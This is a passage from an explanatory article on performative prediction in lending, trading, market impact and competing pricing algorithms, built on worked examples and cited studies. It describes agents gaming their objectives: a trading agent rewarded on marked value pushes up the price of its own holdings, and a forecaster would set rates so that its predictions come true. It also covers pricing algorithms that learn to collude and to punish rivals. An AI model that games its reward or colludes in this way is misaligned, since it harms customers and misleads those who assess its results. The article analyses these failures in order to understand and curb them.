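|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | −$2.00 | 0.020 | +71 |
| 9.3% | 8.5% | $0 | 0.078 | +56 |
| 20% | 16% | $0.80 | 0.134 | +39 |
| 30.7% | 23.5% | $0 | 0.180 | +22 |
| 140% | 100% | −$100 | 0 | −150 |

The best interest rate depends on the objective. Profit is highest at 20 per cent, while the change in credit scores is best at a rate of zero. A lender judged only on the accuracy of its default forecasts would do best at 140 per cent, where it can predict with certainty that everyone will default. An agent that controlled both the forecast and the rate, and whose only objective was to minimise squared loss, would therefore have a reason to charge 140 per cent, although in practice nobody would set rates to improve a forecast.

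A lender could also choose the rate that is best for borrowers among those at which it does not lose money. In this example that rate is 9.3 per cent, so this objective, unlike break-even pricing alone, distinguishes between the two self-consistent rates. On 100 loans of 1,000 dollars, moving from 9.3 to 20 per cent earns the lender only 800 dollars more and comes with between seven and eight extra defaults. The higher rate has harmed those borrowers if the burden of higher payments causes the defaults, but if selection causes them, the defaulters are different people who might not have borrowed at the lower rate.

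Profit and the borrower's interest can also conflict over whom to approve. At a fixed interest rate r, the lender expects to break even or profit on anyone whose chance of repayment is at least 1/(1 + r), which is 83 per cent at 20 per cent interest. A loan raises the borrower's score on average when the chance of repayment is above two thirds, so the lender refuses some people whom a loan would help on average. At rates above 50 per cent, the lender's threshold falls below two thirds, and the lender can profit from loans that lower borrowers' scores on average.

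Liu and colleagues mainly studied fairness rules, such as approving the same share of two groups. To comply, a lender might lower its cutoff for the group with lower scores. This helps the group as long as the extra borrowers are likely enough to repay, but if the cutoff falls too far, their defaults lower the group's average score. They prove that such rules can improve, leave unchanged or worsen the position of the group they are meant to protect. Their model covers a single round of lending and leaves out any effect of the interest rate on repayment, so it isolates the harm from approving a loan that the borrower will probably not repay.

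An average over all borrowers can also hide large differences between groups. In *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022) trained classifiers on artificial data in which 80 per cent of people belonged to one group and 20 per cent to another, and people adjusted their features to suit the model. When this response was weak, ordinary retraining converged to a model that classified 89 per cent of the majority and 54 per cent of the minority correctly. Retraining with an objective that gives extra weight to the people a model serves worst also converged, to a model that classified 69 per cent of the majority and 67 per cent of the minority correctly, but overall accuracy fell from 83 to 68 per cent. To choose between these models, a lender has to decide how much accuracy for the majority to give up for the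 minority.

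## What does a trading objective mean when orders move prices?

A large trader's orders move the price while it is still trading, so it sees the market respond within seconds, whereas a lender may wait years to learn how its terms affected repayment.

Suppose a fund buys 10,000 shares when the market price is $20. Its orders push the price up to $20.10, and it pays $20.05 on average. An hour after the last purchase, the price has settled at $20.04. The 6 cents that disappeared are the temporary impact, which arises because the fund wanted more shares than sellers were offering at that moment. The 4 cents that remain are the permanent impact, which may arise because other traders take the purchase as a sign that the fund knows something good about the company. (The figures are an illustration. In practice other news moves the price at the same time, so nobody observes the two parts separately.)

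Traders usually test a strategy on historical prices before they use it. In our example, the test prices all 10,000 shares at the recorded $20. This omits the temporary impact, so the test understates what the fund would have paid. It also omits the permanent impact, so every later price in the test comes from a market in which the fund never bought. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, describe the return an investor sees as the sum of the return in the "market-without-me" and the investor's own impact. A historical test of a new strategy includes only the first.

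A fund that was already trading in the test period has a different problem, because the recorded prices include its own past impact. If it bought every Monday morning, a model fitted to those prices may predict a rise on Monday mornings and generate a buy signal, even though the pattern would vanish if the fund stopped buying then.

### One informed trader

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a trader who accounts for its own effect on the price. An insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth, while noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers take the other side of all these orders, but they see only the total and can't tell the insider's part from the noise. They set a single price equal to the share's expected value given that total. Kyle proves that this market has exactly one equilibrium in which the insider's order and the price both follow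 linear rules. The slope of the pricing rule, λ, is how much each share bought raises the price.

Suppose the share is worth $20.50, the market expects $20, and λ is $0.00001. An insider who buys x shares then expects a profit of (0.50 − 0.00001x)x dollars.

| Shares bought | Average clearing price | Expected profit | Profit in a test at the frozen price of $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20.10 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
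| 25,000 | $20.25 | $6,250 | $12,500 |
| 40,000 | $20.40 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| 50,000 | $20.50 | $0 | $25,000 |
| 60,000 | $20.60 | −$6,000 | $30,000 |

The slope of profit is 0.50 − 0.00002x, which is zero at 25,000 shares. The insider stops there, although the share is still 25 cents too cheap, because a larger order would raise the price of every share in it. Under the frozen-price test, no order size is best, since each extra share appears to add 50 cents of profit.

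Profit follows the same parabolic shape as in the chair workshop example. If the same opportunity came up every day, and a trader raised its order whenever the last clearing price was below $20.50, the order would settle at 50,000 shares. This stable point is twice the optimal order and earns no profit.

λ depends on how well the noise traders' orders hide the insider's. In Kyle's equilibrium, λ is half the standard deviation of the share's value divided by the standard deviation of the noise traders' total order. With standard deviations of 50 cents and 25,000 shares, λ is $0.00001, as in the example. If the standard deviation of the noise traders' order doubled, λ would halve, and the insider could buy 50,000 shares at the same $20.25 and earn $12,500 at the noise traders' expense.

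λ also depends on what the market makers expect of the insider. Suppose the insider made a habit of buying twice as much for any given mispricing, and the market makers knew it. Each share bought would then be weaker evidence of a high value, and λ would fall to $0.000008. An order for 50,000 shares would earn $5,000 instead of nothing. So the same order has two different profits, one if it surprises the market and another if the market has adjusted to it, and a distribution map has to specify which of them it describes. In this model the choice makes no difference to the best order, which is 25,000 shares either way.

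When there are many successive auctions, the insider spreads the purchase over them. Kyle shows that, as trading becomes continuous, the price absorbs the insider's information at a steady rate and reaches the full value only at the end. Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov (2014), in *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments*, extend the single-auction result to several traders with imperfect information. They prove that there is exactly one linear equilibrium under almost any pattern of correlation between the share's value, the traders' signals and the noise.

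### Several traders with the same signal

Trading firms buy similar data and fit similar models, so they often find the same opportunities. Suppose n traders all know that the share is worth $20.50, and that buying 50,000 shares in total would raise the price to that value. Each trader's best order is half of what the others leave of those 50,000 shares, just as each water bottler produced half of what its neighbour left. In equilibrium each buys 50,000/(n + 1) shares.

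| Traders | Shares each | Average clearing price | Profit each | Profit of all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | $20.25 | $6,250 | $6,250 |
| 2 | 16,667 | $20.33 | $2,778 | $5,556 |
| 4 | 10,000 | $20.40 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| 9 | 5,000 | $20.45 | $250 | $2,250 |

The table keeps λ at $0.00001. Market makers who knew there were four informed traders would lower it to $0.000008, and each trader would then earn $1,250. Profits would still fall as more informed traders entered, but more slowly. Traders who colluded could instead share a single order for 25,000 shares and keep the whole $6,250.

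A trader can mispredict its profit even if it correctly estimates its own effect on the price. Suppose each of the four traders considers an order for 25,000 shares and, after accounting for that effect, predicts a profit of $6,250. If all four place their orders, the price rises by a dollar to $21, and each loses $12,500.

Competition also speeds up trading. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) finds that, in a model with many auctions, traders who share the same information trade so aggressively that most of it enters the price very quickly. As the auctions become more frequent, all of it enters immediately, whereas Kyle's single insider still trades gradually.

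### The square-root law

Kyle's impact is a straight line, but the measured impact of large orders is a curve. A fund that wants 50,000 shares normally splits the purchase into many small orders, and researchers call the whole a metaorder. Its average impact, as a fraction of the price, approximately follows

I = Yσ√(Q/V).

Here Q is the size of the metaorder, V the number of shares traded in the market per day, σ the share's daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price change) and Y a number near 1. If V is 1.25 million shares, σ is 2 per cent and Y is 1, a purchase of 50,000 shares raises a $20 price by 0.4 per cent, or 8 cents. A purchase four times as large raises it by 16 cents.

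The time taken to trade does not appear in the formula, which Bouchaud and colleagues consider more surprising than the square root itself. A metaorder that makes up 1 per cent of the market's trading while it lasts has about the same impact as one of the same size spread over ten times as long, which makes up only 0.1 per cent. But according to Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer (2012), in *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation*, the formula holds only when Q is well below a day's volume, typically at most 20 per cent of it. A trader in a greater hurry may exhaust the available offers and move the price much further.

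The best measurements come from Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks*, which used records of every trading account for all liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Most earlier researchers had data from one broker or fund, or had to guess which small orders belonged together. Under the square-root law, impact is proportional to Q raised to the power 0.5. The measured power averaged 0.489 across 2,299 estimates for individual stocks, or 0.500 after correction for a statistical bias, and 0.493 across 1,293 individual traders. The average value of Y was 0.842. Sato and Kanazawa reject two prominent theories that predict the power should differ from stock to stock.

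This is strong evidence about the shape of the curve but weaker evidence about how much of the price change the orders caused, because traders choose when to buy and some of the increases might have happened without their orders.

The value of Y is also harder to measure without account records. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reconstructs metaorders in Apple shares from anonymous orders and again finds a power of one half. But correcting for errors in the reconstruction lowers its estimate of Y from about 0.7 to about 0.34, which would roughly halve a fund's predicted costs.

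A fund also cannot easily check the formula on its own trades, because the impact in the example is only 0.4 per cent and the share typically moves by 2 per cent a day. Caccioli and colleagues note that the price quite often moves in the opposite direction to the average impact.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of the square-root law. Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, starts from the observation that price changes are nearly uncorrelated over time, because traders exploit any pattern until it disappears. If the market also adjusts to each participant's regular stream of orders, the price changes that this stream causes will be uncorrelated too, and the typical size of a sum of n uncorrelated changes grows with √n. Bouchaud and colleagues at the investment firm Capital Fund Management object that a typical size is not an average, since a random walk can stray far from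 its starting point even though its average displacement is zero. They add that the adjustment would require identifying which anonymous trades came from the same participant. They also argue that if the explanation depends on a regular stream, a large order placed long after the previous one should break the law. This does not seem to fit the data they know of, though they intend to look at it again.

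One explanation of price impact is mechanical, with impact depending on the volumes that buyers and sellers have to match. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) supports this explanation with Tokyo data. The small orders that make up a metaorder also follow a square-root law once the market has had time to absorb them, and the impact of each then fades in inverse proportion to the square root of the elapsed time.

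The cause of price impact matters to a trader who will later sell the shares. In Kyle's model, impact is permanent because it reflects what the insider knows about the company. Bouchaud and colleagues describe measured impact as decaying towards zero. A fund that plans to sell next month would expect its purchase to have raised next month's price if impact is permanent, but not if it decays.

### Profits that exist only on paper

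Now suppose the share is worth exactly its price of $20 and the fund has no special information. It buys 50,000 shares in small pieces, each at the current price, and every share bought permanently raises the price by $0.00001. The price ends at $20.50. The fund pays $20.25 per share on average, less than in the single auction, where all the shares traded at the final price.

Most funds value their holdings at the latest market price (marking to market), so this fund's accounts show a gain of 25 cents a share, or $12,500. When the fund sells the shares in small pieces, the price falls back along the same path to $20, the average sale price is again $20.25, and the gain disappears.

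The fund's accounts on the day of purchase would have shown the same $12,500 if the share had really been worth $20.50, because the fund would have made the same purchases at the same prices. In that case, though, it could have kept the money by holding the shares until other investors recognised their value.

An agent rewarded with each day's change in marked value will therefore learn to buy. The paper gain grows with the square of the purchase, so buying 100,000 shares would produce a paper gain of $50,000. If the reward period ends before the resale, the agent's best policy is to buy until it runs out of money or reaches a position limit. If the period includes the resale, the later losses cancel the earlier gains.

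The frozen-market objective would have been safer here. With the price held at $20, buying shares worth $20 earns nothing, so the whole $12,500 comes from steering the price. In the pricing and lending examples, accounting for the market's response gave the agent a more accurate estimate of its profit. This agent also predicts the response correctly, but that leads it to push the price up, because its objective values the entire holding at the price of the last share.

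Caccioli and colleagues criticise marking to market for this reason. A market price is a marginal price, the amount a seller would get for a very small number of shares. They point out that 10 per cent of a company is worth less than ten times as much as 1 per cent of it. They propose valuing a holding at what the owner could expect to receive by selling all of it in small, equal pieces. Under the square-root law, the average discount over the whole sale is two thirds of the final impact, because the average of √x between 0 and 1 is two thirds. The value of Q shares at a market price p is then

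pQ(1 − ⅔I(Q)).

When the fund buys 50,000 shares, it raises the price by 8 cents and pays an average of 5.3 cents above the starting price. Marking to market therefore shows a gain of 2.7 cents a share, or about $1,300. But selling the shares would bring in an average of 5.3 cents less than the new price, so the impact-adjusted accounts show a loss of about $1,300. An agent rewarded on the adjusted value would buy only if it expected the price to rise by more than the cost of selling. Using the adjusted value removes the reward for pushing up the price of the agent's own holdings, but limits on manipulation are still needed because a trader could profit from the higher price through another contract.

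The square-root law applies to the running total of a metaorder. If it applied to each order separately, a trader could profit from pushing prices. Suppose each order of 100 shares permanently raised the price by one cent, and an order of 900 shares moved it by only three. A trader could buy 900 shares in nine small orders, at an average of 5 cents above the starting price, then sell them all in one order at 6 cents above it, and repeat this for unlimited profit. In fact, the nine purchases would raise the price by about three cents rather than nine, and the scheme would lose money. Caccioli and colleagues cite an argument by Huberman and Stanzl that impact must be linear to rule out such schemes, provided that successive orders are uncorrelated and some other assumptions hold. Real markets don't meet those assumptions.

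### Borrowed money and August 2007

Valuation errors are more dangerous when a fund has borrowed to buy its holdings. Suppose a fund owns assets with a market value of $90 million and owes $80 million. Its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own capital, is 9. If selling everything would lower the price by 15 per cent, the average discount is 10 per cent and the sale raises $81 million. The fund repays its debt and keeps $1 million. If selling everything would lower the price by 18 per cent, the average discount is 12 per cent and the sale raises $79.2 million. The fund is then bankrupt, although its accounts showed $10 million of capital before the sale.

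Caccioli and colleagues show that the fund fails when its leverage multiplied by the impact of a full sale exceeds 3/2. Even below this limit, the fund's leverage rises when it starts selling, because the first sales lower the value of its remaining holdings. In the case with a 15 per cent impact, leverage peaks at more than double its starting level, so the lenders may intervene before the fund can finish selling. They found that this is not a serious problem for very liquid assets such as large stocks, but can arise at surprisingly low leverage for credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default.

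Impact-adjusted accounts could also cause a feedback loop. If the formula used last week's volatility, a shock would increase the discount on every holding, risk managers would sell, and the sales would increase volatility again. Caccioli and colleagues therefore recommend estimating σ and V over a long window, perhaps six months, and leaving out the most recent week.

Many funds can also lose money together if they hold the same shares. Suppose ten funds each own 50,000 shares with the linear impact of the earlier example. When one sells its shares, the price falls by 50 cents, and the other nine lose a total of $225,000 on paper. If some have borrowed heavily, their lenders may force them to sell too. None of this would appear in a fund's test of its own strategy, even if the test included the fund's own impact.

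Something similar seems to have happened in the week of 6 August 2007, when several quantitative hedge funds suffered unprecedented losses. These funds used statistical models to buy shares that looked cheap and bet against others that looked expensive. Khandani and Lo's *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* quotes the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, who spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If price changes followed a normal distribution, nobody would ever see one such move, so the models that produced this figure had badly misjudged the risk.

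Khandani and Lo tested the hypothesis that funds with similar portfolios had all been cutting their positions. Since they could not see the funds' trades, they simulated portfolios based on five common ways of picking shares. The published version of their paper dates the start of the losses to July and finds that the disruption lasted until the end of the year. The simulations point to two bursts of selling, one from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a longer one from the market opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. A simulated market-making strategy also lost money that week but was profitable before and after. Khandani and Lo infer that real market makers withdrew capital from 8 August, which would have left fewer buyers to absorb the sales. The timing fits the hypothesis well, but the evidence is indirect, and they present their account as a conjecture.

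### When market makers move the price

Market makers can also move prices with the models they use to set their quotes. A market maker offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*, assume that the market price s drifts towards the price r that the dominant model implies:

ds = ε(r − s)dt + σdW.

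In a short time dt, the price closes a fraction ε·dt of the gap between s and r, and the last term adds random noise of size σ. The parameter ε measures how strongly the market follows the model. When ε is zero, only the noise moves the price.

The price r comes from a standard model by Avellaneda and Stoikov, where it is the midpoint between a market maker's two quotes. A market maker that has bought more shares than it has sold lowers both quotes to get rid of the surplus. The formula is r = s − γqσ²(T − t), where q is the surplus, γ is the market maker's aversion to risk and T − t is the time left in the trading session.

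With γ = 0.5, σ = 0.4, a surplus of four shares and five units of time left, r is $1.60 below the market price. If ε is 5, the price falls by 40 cents over the next 0.05 units of time, while the noise typically moves it by 9 cents. The market maker's attempt to sell its surplus lowers the value of that surplus. Its model does not predict this, because in the model only noise moves the price.

A second trader who knows about the effect can sell before the price falls. Kleitsikas and colleagues simulated three strategies: this "performativity-aware" one, the standard one, and a symmetric one that ignores surpluses and always quotes evenly around the market price. The table gives average profits over 1,000 runs with γ = 0.5.

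| ε | Standard | Symmetric | Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.9 | 59.7 | 52.9 |
| 5 | 41.7 | 59.8 | 47.7 |
| 10 | 30.7 | 58.4 | 70.4 |
| 15 | 19.8 | 61.5 | 90.7 |
| 19 | 11.3 | 59.0 | 115.2 |

The standard strategy does worse as its own influence grows. The aware strategy earns the most when ε is 10 or higher, but at ε = 5 it earns less than the symmetric strategy, which requires no knowledge of the effect. The aware strategy's profits also vary much more than the standard strategy's. At ε = 10, the average profit divided by its standard deviation is 2.55 for the aware strategy and 3.88 for the standard one.

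These results show what follows if prices obey the equation. Kleitsikas and colleagues do not estimate ε for any real market, so the simulations don't show which row of the table is realistic. The aware trader's formula also uses the other market makers' surplus, which they would normally keep secret.

The paper calls the aware strategy the "performative optimum" and defines it as the best strategy when a given strategy r* determines the prices. This strategy minimises Risk(θ, D(r*)), as one step of repeated retraining does, whereas the standard performative optimum minimises the performative risk. Kleitsikas and colleagues suggest that their definition also covers a dominant trader who accounts for its own influence, but their calculation keeps the effect of r* fixed while the trader's strategy varies. Their definition of a stable strategy is the usual one.

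A simpler example in the paper shows how far the price rise a market maker expects can differ from the rise its quotes cause. A market maker expects the price to rise by 50 cents over the session and quotes accordingly, although the price has no upward trend of its own. If ε is 5 and the session lasts one unit of time, these quotes cause a rise of $1.25. A market maker who re-optimises will expect $1.25, and the new quotes would cause a rise of $2.08. Further rounds give $2.60, $2.60 and $2.17, and the expected rise keeps shrinking until it falls below one cent at the thirteenth round. The only stable strategy is to expect no change. Kleitsikas and colleagues warn that re-optimisation need not converge in general. It does converge here, but only after the expected rise has grown to about five times its initial size.

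In the model with surpluses, the stable strategy lowers r by γqσ²(e^(ε(T − t)) − 1)/ε. This reduction is reasonable when ε is small, but it grows exponentially with the time left. At ε = 5 and with two units of time left, a surplus of one share would put r about $350 below a market price of $100. The simulations do not include the stable strategy, and at most values of ε in the table, no market maker could use it except in the last moments of a session.

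The aware strategy is also limited, because it profits from traders who follow the standard model. If enough of them switched to it, their new quotes would determine r and change the price movements that the strategy exploits. Kleitsikas and colleagues leave open the case of several competing aware traders.

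## What changes when competitors respond?

The performativity-aware market maker does well only until its competitors adapt. Customers and borrowers also respond to an agent, but a competitor sets its own prices in response, aims to raise its own profit, and may be running a learning algorithm too.

### Two sellers and several best prices

Suppose two publishers sell rival phrasebook apps, and an extra copy costs them nothing. A publisher that charges p euros while its rival charges r sells 100 − 2p + r copies a week. Each extra euro on its own price loses two sales, one of which goes to the rival. (The figures are an illustration.)

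If a publisher takes r as given, its profit p(100 − 2p + r) is highest at a price of (100 + r)/4. When both publishers choose this way, both charge 33.33 euros, sell about 67 copies and earn about 2,222 euros.

If the first publisher announces a price p and keeps to it, knowing that the rival will then charge (100 + p)/4, its sales will be 125 − 1.75p and its best price is 35.71 euros. It earns about 2,232 euros, while the rival charges 33.93 euros and earns about 2,302. The water bottler that committed first gained at its neighbour's expense, but here the leader's higher price sends customers to the follower, so each publisher would prefer the other to go first.

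Joint profit is highest when both publishers charge 50 euros, and each sells 50 copies and earns 2,500 euros. This price is hard to maintain without an agreement or a threat, because a publisher that expects its rival to stay at 50 would earn the most by cutting its own price to 37.50. Its profit would rise to about 2,812 euros, and its rival's would fall to 1,875.

| What the publishers do | Prices | Weekly profits |
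|---|---|---|
| Both take the rival's price as given | 33.33 and 33.33 | 2,222 and 2,222 |
| The first anticipates the rival's reply | 35.71 and 33.93 | 2,232 and 2,302 |
| Both maximise joint profit | 50 and 50 | 2,500 and 2,500 |

The performatively optimal price depends on how the publisher assumes its rival will respond. It is 33.33 if the rival will stay at 33.33 regardless, 35.71 if the rival will reply in its own interest, and 50 if the rival will match any price. The optimal price is therefore well defined only once the distribution map D(θ) specifies one of these responses.

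### Equilibria with several learners

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extend the framework to several agents, or players, whose decisions jointly determine the data that each of them sees. Let θᵢ be the decision of player i, θ₋ᵢ the decisions of all the others, and θ the full list. In most applications a player's loss depends directly only on its own decision and its own data. A list of decisions θ is then a performatively stable equilibrium if, for every player i,

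Riskᵢ(θᵢ, Dᵢ(θ)) ≤ Riskᵢ(θᵢ′, Dᵢ(θ)) for every alternative θᵢ′.

It is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i,

Riskᵢ(θᵢ, Dᵢ(θ)) ≤ Riskᵢ(θᵢ′, Dᵢ(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ)) for every alternative θᵢ′.

Both definitions hold the other players' decisions fixed, but only the second includes the effect that changing a player's decision has on that player's own data.

The price of 33.33 euros is a Nash equilibrium between the publishers. If both treat their sales as fixed, as the workshop's pricing agent did, they keep raising their prices until nobody buys, which happens at 100 euros each. A publisher whose rival gave its app away would run out of buyers at 50 euros. When both raise prices, each increase sends some customers to the other publisher, which can then raise its own price further before it runs out of buyers.

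The stable and optimal prices also depend on who counts as a player. Narang and colleagues treat competitors as players and only customers as the source of data. If the first publisher instead treats its rival's price as part of the data, its stable price is 33.33 and its optimal price is 35.71, as with the two water bottlers.

### When joint retraining settles

Suppose every player refits its model to the latest data at the same time. For a single agent, convergence depended on the ratio εβ/γ. With several players, Narang and colleagues combine the individual ratios into

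ρ = √(sum over all players of (εᵢβᵢ/γ)²).

The sensitivity εᵢ now limits how far player i's data move when any of the players' decisions change, and γ measures how strongly the players' losses curve. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. The proof follows the one for a single agent. Six players with individual ratios of 0.4 have this guarantee (ρ = 0.98), but adding a seventh with the same ratio raises ρ to 1.06 and removes it.

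Plain profit has no curvature, so Narang and colleagues subtract a quadratic penalty from it in their pricing example. If each publisher subtracts 2p², its best price given current sales is a quarter of those sales, and ρ is 0.79. Starting from 30 and 10 euros, the prices move to 12.50 and 27.50, then 25.63 and 14.38, then 15.78 and 24.22, and eventually settle at 20 each.

The Nash equilibrium of the same penalised game is 14.29. It does better on the penalised objective than the stable equilibrium, 816 against 800. But if the penalty is a mathematical device and not a real cost, the publishers earn 1,224 euros at the Nash equilibrium and 1,600 at the stable one. Both amounts are well below the 2,222 euros they would earn at a Nash equilibrium without a penalty.

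Narang and colleagues guarantee a single Nash equilibrium if ρ is below one half and the steering part of the players' gradients meets a further condition. This condition always holds in their linear pricing model. It holds for platforms that forecast the same election if competitors' effects on a platform's data are small compared with the platform's own. The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the publishers have exactly one Nash equilibrium even without a penalty (γ = 0).

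Narang and colleagues also simulated Uber and Lyft setting prices in eleven parts of Boston. They took the base demand from real rides and assumed, as a rule of thumb, that a 50 per cent price increase cuts demand by 75 per cent. The two companies' combined revenue was lower at the stable equilibrium than at the Nash equilibrium, though the difference was small when each was compared with the best joint outcome. The simulation is weak evidence of the companies' actual earnings, because its "revenue" multiplies demand by the change from a nominal fare and leaves out the fare itself.

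### Retraining in an unknown market

A firm can't check whether ρ is below 1 without knowing how its market responds. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) replaces the product of ε and β with one number for each player, which the players can estimate while they retrain. This number is the most that the shift in a player's data can change the slope of that player's loss, per unit change in the joint decision. Retraining converges if γ exceeds the square root of the sum of the squares of these numbers. With finite samples, the guarantee requires γ to be more than twice that root.

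To enforce the condition, the algorithm has the players update their estimates after each round and add a quadratic penalty to their losses if γ is too small. In the experiments, γ was set to 2.1 times the estimated root.

In the publishers' example, this guarantee can reduce profits. If their prices always move together, the estimated root is 1, the penalty is 1.05p² and the publishers settle at 32.26 euros, close to the Nash price. If the prices have also moved in opposite directions, the estimate rises to 3, the penalty triples and the publishers settle at 13.70 euros, where each earns about 1,180 euros. The market is the same in both cases, but the final price depends on which price changes the algorithm observed.

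Zhong and colleagues report much better results than this. In a simulated oil market with 28 exporting countries, at the weakest market response, total revenue was about 618 billion dollars with their algorithm and 85 billion with ordinary retraining. In a ride-share simulation, at the strongest response, the totals were about 215,000 and 50,000 dollars. They attribute the ride-share result to their algorithm setting prices about 5 per cent lower than the other methods did.

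The responses again come from formulas, so these figures test the algorithm more than any real market. The oil result may also depend partly on how the problem is set up. Each country's decision is a change from its 2021 exports, so a penalty on large decisions keeps every country near its historical output and restrains overproduction. An equivalent penalty on total output would not tie countries to their historical levels.

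### Many forecasters and chaos

Competitors can destabilise a market even when each learns cautiously. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) considers hedge funds that all forecast the same price from the same indicators. Each fund's forecast pushes the price the opposite way, by an amount that depends on the fund's capital. The funds' collective influence is the sum of these effects.

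Every fund forecasts with a weighted average of the indicators and measures its loss as squared error. After each round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the slope of its loss, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The learning rate determines how much the weights change in response to the slope.

In this model, a set of forecasts is stable exactly when it minimises the funds' total loss, so stable forecasts are also optimal, and vice versa, as they were for the wheat ministry. If the funds' learning rates are small enough for their collective influence, their forecasts converge to that point, even if the funds start from different weights and learn at different rates.

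The order of the conditions matters, because for any fixed learning rate a large enough collective influence can produce chaos. Suppose there are two uncorrelated indicators of equal variance and equal importance, each fund has an influence of 0.5, and all learn at a rate of 0.1. Near the stable point, each round multiplies the funds' common error by 1 − 0.1(1 + L), where L is the collective influence. With 37 funds the factor is −0.95 and the error shrinks towards zero, but with 39 funds it is −1.05 and the error grows, even though each fund uses the same method as before.

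Piliouras and Yu prove that chaos can occur with only two indicators. They use Li and Yorke's definition, which requires uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close but never stay close. A trader who knew the rules exactly but the starting weights only approximately could then fail to predict the price. The definition doesn't require most starting points to behave like this, and the proof covers only one learning rule, so it shows that competition between forecasters can cause disorder, but not that it does so in financial markets. Real funds also aim for profit, which depends more on beating other funds than on how accurate the funds are collectively.

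A much weaker form of stability still holds. Farina and Perdomo extend their result on stable mixtures to several players. If every player uses a no-regret algorithm, the mixture of all the joint decisions they make is performatively stable, to within the largest regret per round of any player. The decisions themselves may never converge.

### High prices from ignoring the rival

In the models so far, players mistakenly ignore their own effect on the data. A seller that estimates this effect from price trials, as Besbes and Zeevi's seller did, can still make the mistake of ignoring its rival.

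In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) study competing sellers whose algorithms run price experiments but ignore competitors' prices. In their simulations, as with the publishers, demand is linear in both prices, plus random noise. A seller that can't see its rival's price can't tell whether a change in its demand comes from that price or from noise.

Ignoring the rival's price is harmless if it moves independently of the publisher's own. The publisher can then correctly estimate from its records that each extra euro loses two sales. But suppose both publishers happen to raise and lower their test prices in the same weeks. Whenever the first charges a euro more, it loses two customers because of its own increase and gains one because of the rival's. It therefore estimates a slope of −1 when the true slope is −2, and underestimates how many sales a higher price loses.

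| How far the rival's price moves with each euro | Slope the seller estimates | Price at which both settle | Weekly profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 33.33 | 2,222 |
| 0.50 | −1.5 | 40 | 2,400 |
| 1 | −1 | 50 | 2,500 |

In the last row, two sellers who have never communicated charge the cartel price, and each has a demand model that fits its own records perfectly.

Hansen and colleagues find that the outcome depends on how informative the price experiments are. Long-run prices are close to the Nash equilibrium if noise hides most of the effect of a price change. If sales reveal the effect clearly, the sellers' experiments become correlated, and prices rise above the Nash level and can reach the joint monopoly level. Two similar algorithms with nearly noise-free data tend to draw the same conclusions and change prices at the same time, while random variation in sales leads them to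 change prices at different times.

A publisher could break the correlation by drawing its trial prices at random. It would then find that it should cut its price from 50 to 37.50, which would raise its profit as long as the rival stayed at 50. If both publishers corrected their models, however, their prices would return to 33.33. Customers would pay less, and each publisher would earn 278 euros a week less than before.

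### Learned punishment

Algorithms that do observe past prices can keep prices high by a different mechanism. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let sellers compete repeatedly using Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each action will eventually earn in each situation. Here the action is a price, and the situation includes recent prices.

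The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. When one of them cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a limited time, then gradually returned to the higher price. The result held when the sellers had different costs or demand, when there were more of them, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

In the publishers' example, a short punishment can be enough to deter a price cut. If both start at 50 euros, a publisher that cuts its price to 37.50 gains about 312 euros that week. Each week that both then charge 33.33, it earns 278 euros less than if both had stayed at 50. One week of punishment would leave the cut slightly profitable, but two weeks would make it unprofitable if the publisher values a euro next week at about 67 cents or more today.

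In Hansen and colleagues' model, sellers don't track each other's prices, so they can't threaten to punish one another. The threat of punishment and a biased demand model can both produce a price of 50, but an outsider could distinguish them by forcing one seller's price down for a week. A punishing rival would cut its own price in response and later raise it again, whereas a rival with a biased demand model would see only an unexplained fall in sales.

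The two causes of high prices also need different remedies. If the biased seller could see its rival's prices, it could correct its model, and competition would bring prices down. A Q-learning seller could use the same information to detect and punish a rival's price cuts. A regulator who saw only that prices were high wouldn't know whether to require more transparency or less.

The main objection to the Q-learning experiments is that this kind of trial-and-error learning needs a very large number of rounds, and the experiments keep the sellers' customers and competitors the same throughout. A shop that changes its prices daily could not wait that long, and its market would change in the meantime. Sellers could train their algorithms in a simulation beforehand, but what they learn would then depend on how well the simulated rival resembles the real one.

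### Evidence from petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report their price changes to a public authority. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied its effect in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a 2020 working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in revised form in 2024.

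No public record showed which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how fast it reacted to competitors. A station might adopt the software because its margins were already changing. To isolate adoption that local conditions did not cause, the researchers used adoption across the station's brand, which headquarters largely decides.

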